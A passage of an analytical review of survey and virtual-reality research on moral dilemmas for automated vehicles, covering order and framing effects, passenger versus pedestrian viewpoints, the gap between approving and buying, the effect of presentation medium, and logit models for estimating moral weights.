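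She considers the objection that several frames can act at once. If three frames each independently determined 20% of answers, about 49% of answers would depend on at least one of them (1 − 0.8³). This figure could be far too high, because nobody had studied how such frames combine. She also expects everyday moral judgments to be more stable than answers to strange dilemmas, since framing effects outside ethics tend to shrink when people hold strong attitudes. That is plausible for the belief that torture is wrong, but less reassuring for the crosswalk story, which is strange and has no obvious answer.

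Order effects may also occur because people learn from earlier cases. Someone who has just thought about pushing a man off a bridge may notice for the first time that diverting a trolley also kills somebody. Her answer about the trolley would then differ from the one she would have given at the start, and it might be better. Participants in Wiegmann and colleagues' experiment could not change earlier ratings, so the experiment cannot show whether the two groups would have agreed after seeing all five cases.

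For automated vehicles, it matters more whether a particular result would hold under different wording than whether intuitions are justified in general. A shift of 20 points would leave the Moral Machine's 75% majority for sparing the young in place but could easily reverse its 53% majority for staying on course. People may also answer an identical question differently a few weeks later.

### Randomising the order and other remedies

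Most researchers deal with order effects by randomising the order of the questions. In a hypothetical survey, 200 people judge whether an automated vehicle should swerve in a crosswalk dilemma, and half of them first judge a case in which the vehicle mounts the sidewalk.

| Order | Participants | Want the vehicle to swerve at the crosswalk |
|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk first | 100 | 80 |
| Sidewalk first | 100 | 50 |
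| Both groups together | 200 | 130 (65%) |

Randomising question order gives each order equal weight in the average. But the order still changes the result by 30 percentage points, so the 65% average describes neither group.

The average also depends on what else is in the questionnaire. Suppose there are ten questions in random order, and only the one immediately before the crosswalk dilemma affects the answers to it. The sidewalk story would come immediately before the dilemma for one participant in ten, and the average would be 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77%. If the researcher added a second, equally repugnant story, the average would fall to about 75%, although nobody's views had changed. Randomising lets researchers compare the orders and measure the effect, which they could not do if everyone read the questions in the same order.

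Researchers have tried or proposed several other remedies:

- Schwitzgebel and Cushman made half of their respondents wait 15 seconds before answering and asked them to consider other ways of describing the case. Median response times for the first trolley dilemma doubled from 49 to 98 seconds, but neither the order effects nor the framing effects shrank.
- Expertise did not help either. Philosophers who knew the dilemmas, claimed expertise on them or said they already had a stable opinion showed effects at least as large as other philosophers did. Among 99 ethics specialists, the share who rated the two trolley cases equally rose from 26% to 56% when diverting came second.
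- Schwitzgebel and Cushman's respondents read the disease problem in one wording and the meltdown problem in the other, and their second answers were closer to 50%. This narrows the gap between wordings, but it doesn't reveal which answer people would endorse if they compared both wordings of the same problem.
- Christensen and colleagues put both "kill" and "save" into the text of all 46 of their dilemmas and took both words out of the question, which instead used verbs such as "throw" and "keep". They did not compare the new versions with the old ones, so it is unclear how much this helps.
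- Giving each participant only one dilemma prevents order effects entirely, as in Wiegmann and colleagues' preliminary study. They needed 100 students to get 20 ratings of each of five dilemmas, which 20 students could have provided by rating all five. A researcher who wants to estimate separate weights for each participant can't use this remedy, because that takes many choices from the same person.

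## Effects of whose viewpoint is taken and who is driving

Researchers usually ask participants to consider a crosswalk scenario as a pedestrian, a passenger or an observer, although the same person could be both a pedestrian and a passenger on the same day. Answers often differ between these viewpoints.

### Approving of a vehicle and buying one

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, reports six online studies in which Americans judged vehicles that could save pedestrians by killing their own passengers. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral to kill one passenger than ten pedestrians. They also placed the most moral way to program a vehicle on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), with a median of 85. The second study varied the number of pedestrians, and only 23% of participants approved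 of killing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

In the third study, 259 participants imagined riding with someone else, such as a family member, and were also asked to rate how likely they were to buy each vehicle on a scale from 1 to 100. The median rating was 50 for a vehicle that protects its passengers even if ten or twenty pedestrians die, and 19 for one that would sacrifice the participant and the family member. Participants still rated this sacrifice above the midpoint of the morality scale.

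In the fourth study, 267 participants divided 100 points among several algorithms, first by how moral each was, then by how comfortable they were with other people's vehicles using it, and finally by how likely they were to buy it. The algorithm that kills its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for other people's vehicles and 33 for buying. This is the clearest evidence of a gap between approving of an algorithm and being willing to buy it, because participants judged the same algorithm on the same scale.

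### Why the gap need not be an inconsistency

People asked what is moral are judging how vehicles in general should behave, while people asked what they would buy are choosing one vehicle, and their choice hardly affects what everyone else drives.

Suppose every dilemma involves one passenger and ten pedestrians, and everyone rides and walks equally often. A person with a one-in-a-million chance each year of being the passenger then has a ten-in-a-million chance of being one of the pedestrians. The table shows the person's yearly risk of dying in such a dilemma, in millionths.

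| | Others' vehicles save the most lives | Others' vehicles protect their passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Own vehicle saves the most lives | 1 | 11 |
| Own vehicle protects its passengers | 0 | 10 |

A vehicle that protects its passengers lowers its owner's risk by one in a million, whatever other people buy. But everyone is ten times safer if all vehicles save the most lives than if all protect their passengers. A participant can therefore approve of vehicles that save the most lives and want others to have them, yet buy a protective one, without contradiction. This may be selfish, but it is no more inconsistent than supporting a higher tax without making voluntary payments.

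The usual remedy is a law that binds everyone. Participants did not welcome such a law, even though in the table it would cut each person's risk from 10 to 1 and so should appeal to people who care only about surviving. In the fifth study, average support for legally enforcing such sacrifices was below the midpoint in every scenario. In the sixth, the median likelihood of buying was 59 for an unregulated vehicle and 21 for one that the government required to minimise casualties. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that such a law could cause more deaths than it prevents if it delays the adoption of safer vehicles.

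The kind of self-interest shown in the table can't explain this dislike. Participants may distrust the government, or think that the law should not compel anyone to die for others. Some may rarely walk near traffic and so have little to gain. To answer the question, they also had to imagine dying in a crash, which probably made a tiny risk seem larger than it would when buying a car.

### Choosing a setting in the UK and Japan

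*Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* (Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan about vehicles set to always save pedestrians, always save their occupants, save the greater number or choose at random.

| Share of participants who | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Think all vehicles should use their country's favourite setting | 55% (greater number) | 55% (pedestrians) |
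| Would buy that setting | 46% | 57% |
| Would buy "save the occupants" | 23% | 16% |
| The same, if a young relative often rides in the vehicle | 57% | 40% |
| Would buy "save the pedestrians" | 23% | 57% |
| The same, if a young relative is often a pedestrian | 50% | 74% |
| Are likely to buy an automated vehicle, before reading about settings | 74% | 82% |
| Are likely to buy one under the most acceptable compulsory setting | 47% (occupants) | 60% (pedestrians) |

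When the question did not mention relatives, the setting people most often wanted to buy was also the one they most often thought all vehicles should have. The gap between what people wanted to buy and what they thought all vehicles should have was much smaller than in the American studies, perhaps because Takaguchi and colleagues did not ask participants to imagine the vehicle killing them.

Takaguchi and colleagues call the shift towards protecting relatives a framing effect, although mentioning a child who often rides in the vehicle adds a new fact. Each participant answered both versions in turn, which made the contrast obvious. The researchers acknowledge that their wording may have primed people to change their answers.

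Compulsion may explain little of the drop in willingness to buy under a compulsory setting, because participants gave the first rating before reading whom each vehicle would save. A better comparison is the share who were likely to buy under at least one of the three settings, about 77% in the UK and 79% in Japan. This supports the researchers' view that offering a choice of settings would sell more vehicles. They argue that getting more people to use automated vehicles probably affects road deaths more than which setting the vehicles have. But a free choice would also let every buyer move to the bottom row of the earlier table.

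Participants also chose between vehicles priced at £15,000, £19,000 and £23,000. The average UK participant disliked a switch from "save the greater number" to "save the pedestrians" as much as a price rise of £10,700, whereas in Japan the same switch was as welcome as a price cut of £4,180. The UK figure exceeds the £8,000 difference between the lowest and highest prices, so it is an extrapolation from the model, and I would not treat it as an amount people would really pay.

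### Passengers, pedestrians and observers

Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, adapted drawings from the Moral Machine and told participants to imagine being the passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Some participants had five seconds to answer, while others had 30 seconds online or 60 in the laboratory. The table shows how often participants in two of the seven studies chose to kill the pedestrian or pedestrians. The first study collected 609 usable answers about one passenger and one pedestrian. In the last, 128 people in Denmark judged 28 dilemmas with groups of different sizes.

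| Viewpoint | Online, 5 seconds | Online, 30 seconds | Laboratory, 5 seconds | Laboratory, 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 18% | 29% | 32% | 43% |
| Observer | 24% | 38% | 39% | 50% |
| Passenger | 23% | 42% | 55% | 58% |

People were more likely to protect the passenger when they imagined being the passenger, but in the online study most still chose to sacrifice the passenger. The difference between the passenger and pedestrian viewpoints was larger in the laboratory under time pressure. Participants there judged every dilemma from all three viewpoints, so they could see what the researchers were varying and may have adjusted their answers accordingly.

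Across the six online studies, participants told to be observers answered much like passengers and differently from pedestrians. Frank and colleagues suggest that this is because most participants often travelled by car. If so, telling people to be observers does not stop them from taking the viewpoint of someone in a car.

When answering quickly, participants favoured the pedestrian, which Frank and colleagues attribute to an intuitive rule against harming innocent people in the street. In the 2021 survey with a fifteen-second limit, hurried participants also endangered the passengers more often, and the researchers suspected an instinct to swerve. Frank and colleagues' second study counts against that explanation, because participants answering quickly still favoured the pedestrian when the vehicle was heading for a barrier and would hit the pedestrian only if it swerved.

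The size of the time effect is less certain. In the first study, the researchers excluded people who had 30 seconds but answered in under seven, and people who greatly overran the five-second limit. This removed a quarter of the sample, including the quickest members of the 30-second group, who may have held different views. The laboratory study excluded nobody and found a smaller effect in the same direction.

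### How many lives outweigh one's own

*Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (Mayer, Bell and Buchner, 2021) reports four experiments on how people weigh self-protection against the number of lives at stake, each with 312 to 388 participants in Germany. Two experiments pitted one passenger against one, two, five or ten pedestrians, and the other two pitted one pedestrian against the same numbers of passengers.

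With one life on each side, participants mostly wanted to spare the pedestrian. As the number of lives on the other side grew, more participants were willing to sacrifice themselves, and most accepted their own death to save several people, whether they imagined being a passenger or a pedestrian. But the answers from these two perspectives still differed significantly at ten lives to one in all four experiments.

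Participants may have volunteered to die because it sounds noble. To check this, Mayer and colleagues asked another 1,380 people to imagine being a pedestrian whose survival would cost five passengers their lives. Of those who answered directly, 41.0% wanted the vehicle to save them. The others read this statement together with one about their month of birth, and reported only whether they agreed with exactly one statement or with both or neither. Nobody could work out an individual's opinion from this answer, but the researchers could estimate the overall share. When the second statement was "I was born in November or December", the expected share answering "both or neither" was

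πp + (1 − π)(1 − p)

Here π is the share who want the vehicle to save them, and p is the share of people born in those months, about 0.158 in Germany. The estimate of π was 40.1%, almost the same as in the direct group. Mayer and colleagues therefore reject a wish to look good as the explanation for the self-sacrifice. The difference between the two groups has a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points, so the comparison rules out only a large distortion.

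Some of the 40% may also have had a reason other than survival. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving says that people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't. A participant who agrees would save the pedestrian whichever viewpoint they were asked to take.

The effect of viewpoint also depends on how deadly the alternative looks. Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019), in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, showed 184 people virtual-reality scenes in which a vehicle endangered either its two occupants or two pedestrians. When sparing the pedestrians meant hitting a parked van, nearly everyone preferred to endanger the occupants, including people who viewed the scene from inside the vehicle. Participants probably expected the occupants to survive the collision. When it meant going off a cliff, the odds of this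 choice were 5.3 times as high for people with an observer's viewpoint as for those with a passenger's, and 3.6 times as high for those with a pedestrian's. In other scenes, where both groups at risk were pedestrians, viewpoint had no significant effect on choices.

### A human driver or an automated vehicle

About half of Kallioinen and colleagues' participants judged human drivers instead of automated vehicles, and the two groups' judgments were similar overall. In a second study, 368 people watched simple animations in which swerving endangered one person and staying on course endangered one to four. For automated vehicles, support for swerving rose once there were two people in the way, whatever viewpoint participants took. When swerving would endanger a human driver, participants who took a pedestrian's viewpoint tended to favour it even with one life on each side, while observers did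 so only when there were four pedestrians.

Kallioinen and colleagues interpret the pedestrians' answers as self-preservation, but another result from the same study does not fit that explanation. When swerving would endanger a different pedestrian, people who imagined standing in a human driver's path favoured swerving only if it would save at least three lives, whereas other participants favoured it at two. Self-preservation should have made the people in the driver's path more willing to accept swerving, because it would have saved them. Mayer and colleagues also found strong effects of viewpoint using only automated vehicles, so there is little reason to think that automation makes people impartial.

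People may treat a passenger in the usual driver's seat as partly a driver. In one of Frank and colleagues' studies, participants who imagined being the passenger chose to kill the pedestrian in 18% of cases when the drawing showed the passenger in the front left seat, and in 45% when it showed the passenger in the back. The vehicle drove itself in both versions, and the drawing showed no steering wheel. Frank and colleagues think people hold someone in the usual driver's seat more responsible, even when that person has no control over the vehicle.

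In the fifth American study, people found a sacrifice about equally moral whether a human driver or an algorithm made it, but they were more willing to have the law require it of algorithms than of human drivers. This distinction is reasonable because a law can specify in advance what software must do, while a frightened driver is unlikely to obey a law that requires steering into a wall.

Huang, van Cranenburgh and Chorus (2020), in *Death by automation*, studied whether a death counts for more when an automated vehicle causes it. They had about 400 people in The Hague and Delft choose between transport policies for 2045. Each policy came with a yearly number of deaths from conventional vehicles, from technical failures in automated ones and from deliberate misuse such as hacking, as well as a reduction in travel time. The model gave each policy a value:

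V = βC + (1 + λ₁)βT + (1 + λ₂)βM + γR

C, T and M are the three numbers of deaths, R is the change in travel time, β is the weight of a death caused by a conventional vehicle, and γ is the weight of travel time. A death from a technical failure counts the same as one caused by a conventional vehicle if λ₁ is 0, and twice as much if λ₁ is 1.

An earlier Dutch study estimated that people weigh a death from a software bug about four times as heavily as a conventional one, and a death from hacking 5.5 times as heavily. Huang and colleagues also found extra weight, but considerably less than public debate suggests. For example, one maker of the technology had claimed that automated vehicles would need to be a thousand times safer to be accepted.

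Part of the extra weight given to automated-vehicle deaths seems to come from the starting point. One group first saw the current Dutch figures of 600 deaths a year from conventional vehicles and none from automated ones. Compared with these figures, every policy reduced conventional deaths and added automated ones. The other group saw an expert's forecast for 2045 that already included 130 to 230 automated deaths. Huang and colleagues conclude that each automated death weighs more partly because there are so few now, and they expect the difference to shrink as such deaths become more common. Only about 25% of the second group said they had considered the forecast, while 54% of the first group said they had considered the current figures, so the experiment may understate the influence of the starting point.

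Giving extra weight to deaths caused by hacking or software bugs is not necessarily a bias. People can reasonably care that a death from hacking may be a killing rather than an accident, and that a software bug may be present in every vehicle of the same model.

### Impartial observers or the people at risk

The case for asking observers is that a rule for everyone should not depend on who happens to benefit. Rawls's veil of ignorance is meant to ensure this. Suppose one passenger and five pedestrians are in danger, and a participant behind the veil has an equal chance of being any of the six. The participant has a five-in-six chance of dying if the car protects the passenger and a one-in-six chance if it saves the pedestrians. With only one pedestrian, the chance is one in two either way, so the veil does not justify the preference most participants express for saving the pedestrian.

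This calculation is closer to the economist John Harsanyi's approach than to that of Rawls, who did not want people behind the veil to rely on such probabilities. Rawls had them compare the worst position under each rule. Here the worst position under both rules is death, so his approach doesn't settle the choice as easily.

An observer differs from someone behind a veil of ignorance. The observer is safe, while the person behind the veil has a stake in the outcome but doesn't know which party they will be. Kallioinen and colleagues found that observers were among the least confident participants when the choice was between children and adults, which doesn't fit well with the idea that distance makes the right answer clearer.

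The argument for asking the people at risk is that their position differs from a passenger's. Passengers choose the ride and benefit from it, while pedestrians may gain nothing from the vehicle that endangers them. Mayer and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly asked passengers and observers, although pedestrians are the largest group of non-motorized road users. Frank and colleagues add that even a representative sample of Americans would probably overrepresent the passenger's view.

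But someone must then decide how much each group's answers count. In the unhurried laboratory condition, imagined passengers chose to kill the pedestrian side in 58% of cases and imagined pedestrians in 43%. At those rates, a panel with four passengers for every pedestrian would make that choice in 55% of cases, and a panel with the opposite mix in 46%. Imagining a role is also a weak substitute for being in it. A student who reads "You are a pedestrian" may not think of what matters to someone who uses a wheelchair and never travels by car.

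A third approach is to have each participant consider both sides. Martin, Kusev and van Schaik (2022), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the gap between approving and buying arises because participants see a crash from only one side. When they made participants aware that a buyer could be either a passenger or a pedestrian, the gap disappeared, and people favoured saving more lives in both their moral judgments and their purchasing answers. Mayer and colleagues describe a related experiment in which participants first considered a dilemma without knowing which of the affected people they would be. In a later dilemma, these participants favoured saving more lives more often than a control group did.

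These results suggest that much of the disagreement between roles comes from what participants are thinking about when they answer. They are weaker evidence about what people would buy. A buyer may be a pedestrian one day, but her survival will then depend on other people's vehicles, and her own purchase will hardly affect it. Thinking about both roles draws attention to the difference, shown in the earlier table, between everyone's vehicles saving the most lives and everyone's protecting their passengers. But the buyer controls only her own row, where the protective vehicle is still slightly safer for her. Researchers could test whether participants have noticed this by asking separately which rule they would vote for and which vehicle they would buy if other people's vehicles stayed the same.

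## Text, drawings, animation and virtual reality

Researchers can also change the medium in which they present a scenario. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) ranks ways of presenting future scenarios by fidelity, from written descriptions through pictures and virtual reality to full physical simulations. Research on automated vehicles has gradually moved toward higher-fidelity presentations.

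Cecchini and colleagues give several reasons for going beyond text. For example, readers fill the gaps in a story differently depending on their background, and a written story may not provoke the anger or empathy that normally accompanies a moral judgment. But a more realistic presentation can change the situation participants think they are judging.

### Drawings compared with animations

Gros and colleagues showed black-and-white drawings to 103 people on a university campus and 3D animations of the same scenarios to another 101. Everyone also read a text description and scored the ten attributes from 1 to 5. The researchers preferred animation to virtual reality because they wanted participants to judge as detached observers, and a headset tends to put people in the position of someone in the scene.

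The largest change came in the non-critical scenario about preserving the car. Preservation of the car scored well above physical harm with drawings, but below it with animation. The table shows the six scenarios in which the scores differed significantly, with the average for drawings first and for animation second.

| Scenario | Physical harm | Perceived vulnerability | Social status | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
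| Preserving the car, non-critical | 2.66 → 3.38 | | | Preservation of the car: 3.81 → 3.11 |
| Visually impaired pedestrian, non-critical | 3.70 → 3.92 | 3.28 → 3.72 | | |
| Gender, non-critical | 3.68 → 3.85 | 1.97 → 2.34 | 1.29 → 1.61 | |
| Gender, critical | 4.60 → 4.60 | 2.04 → 2.60 | 1.29 → 1.66 | |
| Senior, critical | 4.27 → 4.51 | 2.59 → 3.09 | 1.54 → 1.77 | Fair innings: 2.42 → 2.55 |
| Careless pedestrian, critical | 4.46 → 4.70 | | | Moral responsibility: 3.12 → 3.55 |

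Gros and colleagues also compared each attribute across all the scenarios in which it was relevant, and seven of these 20 comparisons were significant. With animation, perceived vulnerability and social status scored higher in both critical and non-critical scenarios, physical harm scored higher in non-critical scenarios, and moral responsibility scored higher in critical ones. Only preservation of the car scored significantly lower with animation, in non-critical scenarios.

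The researchers do not report any correction for the number of tests. If the medium made no difference, about one in 20 comparisons would still be significant, so chance could explain some of the seven significant results but is unlikely to explain them all. A standard correction for 20 tests requires a p-value below 0.0025. Preservation of the car (below 0.0001) and social status in non-critical scenarios (0.0012) meet this threshold. Three of the others probably don't, and two are too close to it to judge from the published figures.

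The tests also seem to treat each person's ratings as independent when an attribute was relevant in several scenarios. Ratings from the same person tend to be similar, so those p-values are probably too small. Preservation of the car avoids this problem because it had only one scenario of each kind, so its drop is the firmest result in the study.

### Whether animation makes people more utilitarian

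Gros and colleagues conclude that animation makes people more utilitarian, and Gros repeats in the dissertation that immersive formats promote outcome-oriented reasoning. In this literature, a utilitarian answer usually means accepting harm to fewer people to prevent harm to more. Participants in the campus study did not have to make that choice, and the researchers instead treated higher relevance scores for certain attributes as a sign of utilitarianism.

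For critical scenarios, the researchers had predicted higher scores with animation than with drawings for physical harm, psychological harm, perceived vulnerability, moral responsibility and fair innings. The score for physical harm barely changed (4.54 with drawings, 4.63 with animation), psychological harm stayed the same and fair innings fell slightly. The significant increases were in vulnerability, moral responsibility and social status.

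Someone who only wants to minimize total harm has no obvious reason to care more about which pedestrian was careless. Gros and colleagues count social status as utilitarian because it reflects a person's benefit to society. Some utilitarians would accept that, but this definition is so broad that almost any increase would support the hypothesis.

In critical scenarios, where safety matters most, preservation of the car scored slightly higher with animation (2.34 against 2.01, not a significant difference). This weakens the evidence from the drop for preservation of the car, which otherwise looks better because it suggests that animation made people put safety before property.

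The animations may have made the situations look more dangerous. After each scenario, participants said whether they thought it was critical. With drawings, 60% recognised the non-critical scenarios as non-critical, compared with 50% with animation. The two groups recognised critical scenarios about equally often (83% and 81%). Gros and colleagues note this "criticality bias" but treat it separately from the supposed shift towards utilitarianism, which it could partly explain.

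A rough calculation suggests how much. Suppose that 10 in 100 participants came to see a non-critical scenario as critical, and then gave the scores that were typical of critical scenarios in the drawings group:

- Physical harm would rise by 0.10 × (4.54 − 3.58) ≈ 0.10, about half of the observed rise of 0.19.
- Preservation of the car would fall by 0.10 × (3.81 − 2.01) = 0.18, about a quarter of the observed fall of 0.70.

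The 10-point difference is an average over eleven scenarios, and it may have been larger in the scenario about preserving the car. Gros and colleagues could check this because they have the answers for each scenario. To the extent that perceived danger explains the result, the medium changed people's beliefs about the facts, and their values may have stayed the same. The choice of medium would still matter, because a vehicle with weights based on answers to the drawings could protect its paintwork in situations where one with weights based on answers to the animations would keep away from a pedestrian.

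The two groups differed in other ways. The researchers studied them about a year apart and did not assign people to them at random. The averages for the drawings are nearly identical to those in the earlier relevance study, so the drawings data are probably largely the same, with the animation group added later. The animation group included 32 people with a master's degree and 17 full-time employees, compared with 15 and 7 in the drawings group.

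Colour, depth, motion and background detail changed together, and Gros and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which of these mattered. The animations also showed each scene from above the vehicle and from behind the pedestrian, and the second viewpoint may have encouraged people to side with the pedestrian.

Gros and colleagues also expected realistic scenes to help participants think of missing attributes, but found no sign of this, as eight people in each group suggested a relevant new one. More of the animation group thought the list of attributes was complete (65 of 101, against 52 of 103), and participants judged the animated scenarios relevant more often (75% against 62%). The researchers interpret this as better understanding, but it could also mean that people have fewer questions after watching a polished film.

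### Six versions of the same choice

In *How does the method change what we measure?*, Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) varied the medium more systematically. Their participants, mostly students, sat in a virtual car heading for two obstacles and chose which one to spare. The obstacles included people of different ages and sexes, as well as animals in the first of two studies.

In the first study, 85 people made 20 choices in a realistic 3D scene and 20 in a version with words and simple symbols on a grey background. About half wore a virtual-reality headset and had roughly four seconds per choice, while the rest used an ordinary screen with no time limit. In the second study, all 93 participants wore headsets and made choices both with the four-second limit and with a limit of 1.2 or 1.6 seconds. There were six conditions in total.

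Across the conditions, participants spared children in about 90% of cases, elderly people in about 10% and women in about 60%. The medium changed these figures little, and Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that text and virtual reality measure much the same thing. They found two exceptions:

- In the second study, participants valued elderly people considerably more in the realistic scene than in the text version. The word "elderly" may reduce a person to their age. The virtual elderly people may also have looked too young, since some participants said they needed longer to tell them apart from other adults.
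- With less than two seconds to answer, participants showed weaker preferences about age. Some may have pressed the wrong button or misjudged who was in front of them. The four-second limit had no such effect, and even without a limit people gave most of their answers within that time.

The study is good evidence that a strong preference for children persists when the medium changes. It is weaker evidence about close decisions, because a moderate effect of the medium is hard to detect when 90% already choose the child. The comparison between headset and screen was also imprecise. On the scale of the statistical model, the preference for the young was 9.5, and the headset could have changed it by anything from −2.3 to +4.4.

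Participants may have tried to be consistent as well, since each saw both the realistic and the text version. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025), a review of 29 papers, describes a trolley experiment in which this seems to have happened. People who started with virtual reality tended to keep their choices when they later read the text, while people who read the text first changed their answers more.

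### The footbridge in virtual reality

Evidence for a large effect of immersion comes mainly from studies of the footbridge dilemma. In *Virtual Morality*, Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016) gave 20 people a joystick with which they could push a man off a virtual footbridge, and 70% did. Of another 20 people who read the dilemma, 20% called pushing acceptable and 10% said they would do it. In a second study with 60 members of the public, 63% of those in virtual reality pushed the man, and 10% of those who read the text approved of pushing him.

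Later experiments found differences in the same direction but of very different sizes. Francis, Terbeck and colleagues (2017), in *Simulating Moral Actions*, gave participants a robotic handle that simulated the physical effort of pushing. Niforatos and Vourvopoulos (2020) used several versions of the trolley dilemma. Pucci and Gagliardi list the share of utilitarian answers in these and other studies:

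| Dilemma | Study | Virtual reality | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | Francis and colleagues, first study | 70% | 20% |
| Footbridge | Francis and colleagues, second study | 63% | 10% |
| Footbridge | A later repetition, with 82 people | 53% | 18% |
| Footbridge | *Simulating Moral Actions*, first study | 54% | 41% |
| Switch | An experiment in which 40 people used both media | 95% | 76% |
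| Switch | Niforatos and Vourvopoulos | 82% | 77% |

The switch dilemma leaves less room for an increase because most people already approve of diverting the trolley when they read about it. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* points out that about 90% of people diverted it in the first immersive version, which matches earlier written surveys. Steering a vehicle towards one group instead of another is more like throwing a switch than pushing a man off a bridge, so the footbridge results probably overstate how much a headset would change answers about automated vehicles.

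Pucci and Gagliardi also report that people in virtual driving studies usually try to minimise harm. Many of those studies had no text group for comparison, so they cannot show whether virtual reality influenced people's choices.

### Why more people push

Francis and colleagues suggest that seeing the five people about to die makes inaction feel worse. The later repetition tested this idea by changing how noticeable the five deaths were and found no significant shift in people's choices, though the effect of virtual reality remained. Gros and colleagues cite this work for the idea that immersion makes people more sensitive to harm, although the experiments count against the version they tested.

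Gros and colleagues also think that animation arouses emotion, which then leads to utilitarian decisions. They did not measure emotion, and studies that did have found conflicting results. In the virtual trolley experiments that Pucci and Gagliardi review, stronger arousal was associated with fewer utilitarian choices in one study and more in another. Francis and colleagues found that heart rates rose on the virtual footbridge but did not predict who pushed someone off it. In *You can't judge me!*, 62 people read dilemmas while researchers measured their skin conductance. Higher arousal was associated with more utilitarian answers only when the dilemma involved direct harm, as on the footbridge.

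The design of the first footbridge experiment suggests some simpler explanations. A voice told participants that they could save the five by pushing the man, that they should do it now if they were going to do it, and that the choice was theirs. They had also just completed a practice task that required them to push a virtual object after a tone. The text group had no such practice and read the footbridge story among nine other dilemmas. Francis and colleagues tested whether the joystick itself encouraged pushing by having people answer written dilemmas with it. They found no effect, but this doesn't rule out an effect of the voice or the practice.

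In the second study, people in the virtual-reality group scored much higher on a measure of psychopathic traits than people in the text group, a difference that random assignment would rarely produce. These traits did not predict choices in that study, so they probably don't explain the result.

### Ratings, choices and actions

The three main studies seem to disagree about how much the medium matters, but they measured different things.

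| | Gros and colleagues | Sütfeld and colleagues | Francis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media compared | Drawings and animation | Text and 3D scenes, screen and headset | Text and headset |
| What participants did | Rated attributes from 1 to 5 | Chose whom to spare | Pushed or did nothing, or answered questions |
| Participant's role | Observer | Driver | Person on the bridge |
| Same task in both media | Yes | Yes | No |
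| Effect of the medium | Some ratings changed, one order reversed | Small, with two exceptions | Large |

Ratings can change without changing the choice. A participant who rates physical harm 4 with drawings and 5 with animation, and preservation of the car 2 with both, would probably make the same decision either way. Only a reversal like the one in the car scenario suggests that the decision might change. Gros and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with Sütfeld and colleagues' finding that choices mostly stay the same.

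The participant's viewpoint may explain another part of the difference. Sütfeld and colleagues kept people in the driver's position throughout, so their viewpoint stayed the same when the medium changed. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* reports a survey with static images in which viewpoint had no effect, although an earlier virtual-reality study had found one. It suggests that pictures fail to capture what people would prefer in realistic settings, and concludes that we should not take the results of such surveys at face value. That conclusion is too strong to draw from one null result, especially since Frank and colleagues found clear effects of viewpoint with drawings, and Mayer and colleagues found them without virtual reality.

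Francis and colleagues changed the task as well as the medium, from answering a question to acting within ten seconds, which may be why their effect is so much larger. They see the effect as evidence that moral judgment and moral action are separate. In *Physical presence during moral action in immersive virtual reality*, 107 people explained their decisions in a dilemma they had either read or experienced through a headset. Those who read it referred more often to abstract principles and to consequences for themselves, such as breaking the law, while those who used a headset referred more often to the people who would be hurt.

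In Gros and colleagues' study, legality scored slightly, but not significantly, higher with animations of vehicles than with drawings. It should have scored lower if the effect described above also occurred with animations. The drop may be absent because participants were still observers who would not be breaking any law themselves.

Behaviour in a simulator is not necessarily a better guide to people's values than an answer on paper. Pucci and Gagliardi describe an experiment in which 32 people drove with poor visibility and had two seconds to react to five pedestrians. 43% of drivers avoided the five when the alternative was to hit one pedestrian, and only 62.5% did when the alternative was an empty lane. Presumably nobody preferred hitting five people to hitting no one, so the drivers who didn't steer into the empty lane must have failed to do what they wanted. If a researcher treated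 their steering as a moral preference, a vehicle programmed to follow that preference would repeat their mistakes.

### When a headset is worth the trouble

The psychologist Domurat argues that virtual reality is useful when the decision under study depends on the person's viewpoint, the emotions of the situation or social context, that standard tasks are enough when only the formal structure of the decision matters, and that vividness alone is no reason to use virtual reality. By this test, a headset suits research on how passengers feel when their vehicle passes close to a pedestrian, but is less suited to Gros and colleagues' survey of detached observers.

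Greater realism also has an ethical limit. Pucci and Gagliardi discuss the principle that researchers should not give someone a virtual experience that feels real if it would be wrong to give them the real one. Current simulations probably stay within this limit because they are unconvincing. Critics quoted in the review complain that participants find themselves on a bridge or in a car without knowing why, and that a disembodied voice or a tone tells them when to decide. A simulation without these flaws would come closer to making people believe they had killed someone.

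For surveys about automated vehicles, it may be enough to state in words what an animation shows, such as the vehicle's speed, its distance from each pedestrian and the chance of injury. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to a drawing or an animation with the same stated facts, then asking how dangerous the situation is, how relevant each attribute is and which path the vehicle should take. If choices in the car scenario still reversed among people who agreed about the danger, that would be much stronger evidence that the animation had changed what they value.

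## Estimating weights from choices that may not be stable

A choice between two paths shows only which one a participant preferred. An ethical goal function also needs weights, such as how much worse a death is than a severe injury. To estimate these weights from choices, researchers need a model of how weights produce choices, and most use the logit model or a close variant.

### From a weighted sum to a probability

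Suppose a participant compares paths x and y. The model splits the value of each path into a part that the researcher can calculate and a random error:

U(x) = V(x) + ε(x)

V(x) is the weighted sum of the path's attributes. The error ε(x) stands for everything else that affects her answer, such as a lapse of attention or a consideration missing from the survey. She chooses x if U(x) is greater than U(y), which happens when

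ε(y) − ε(x) < V(x) − V(y)

Nobody can observe the errors, but the researcher can assume what distribution they follow. If they are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on one side), the probability that she chooses x is

P(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V(x) − V(y)))

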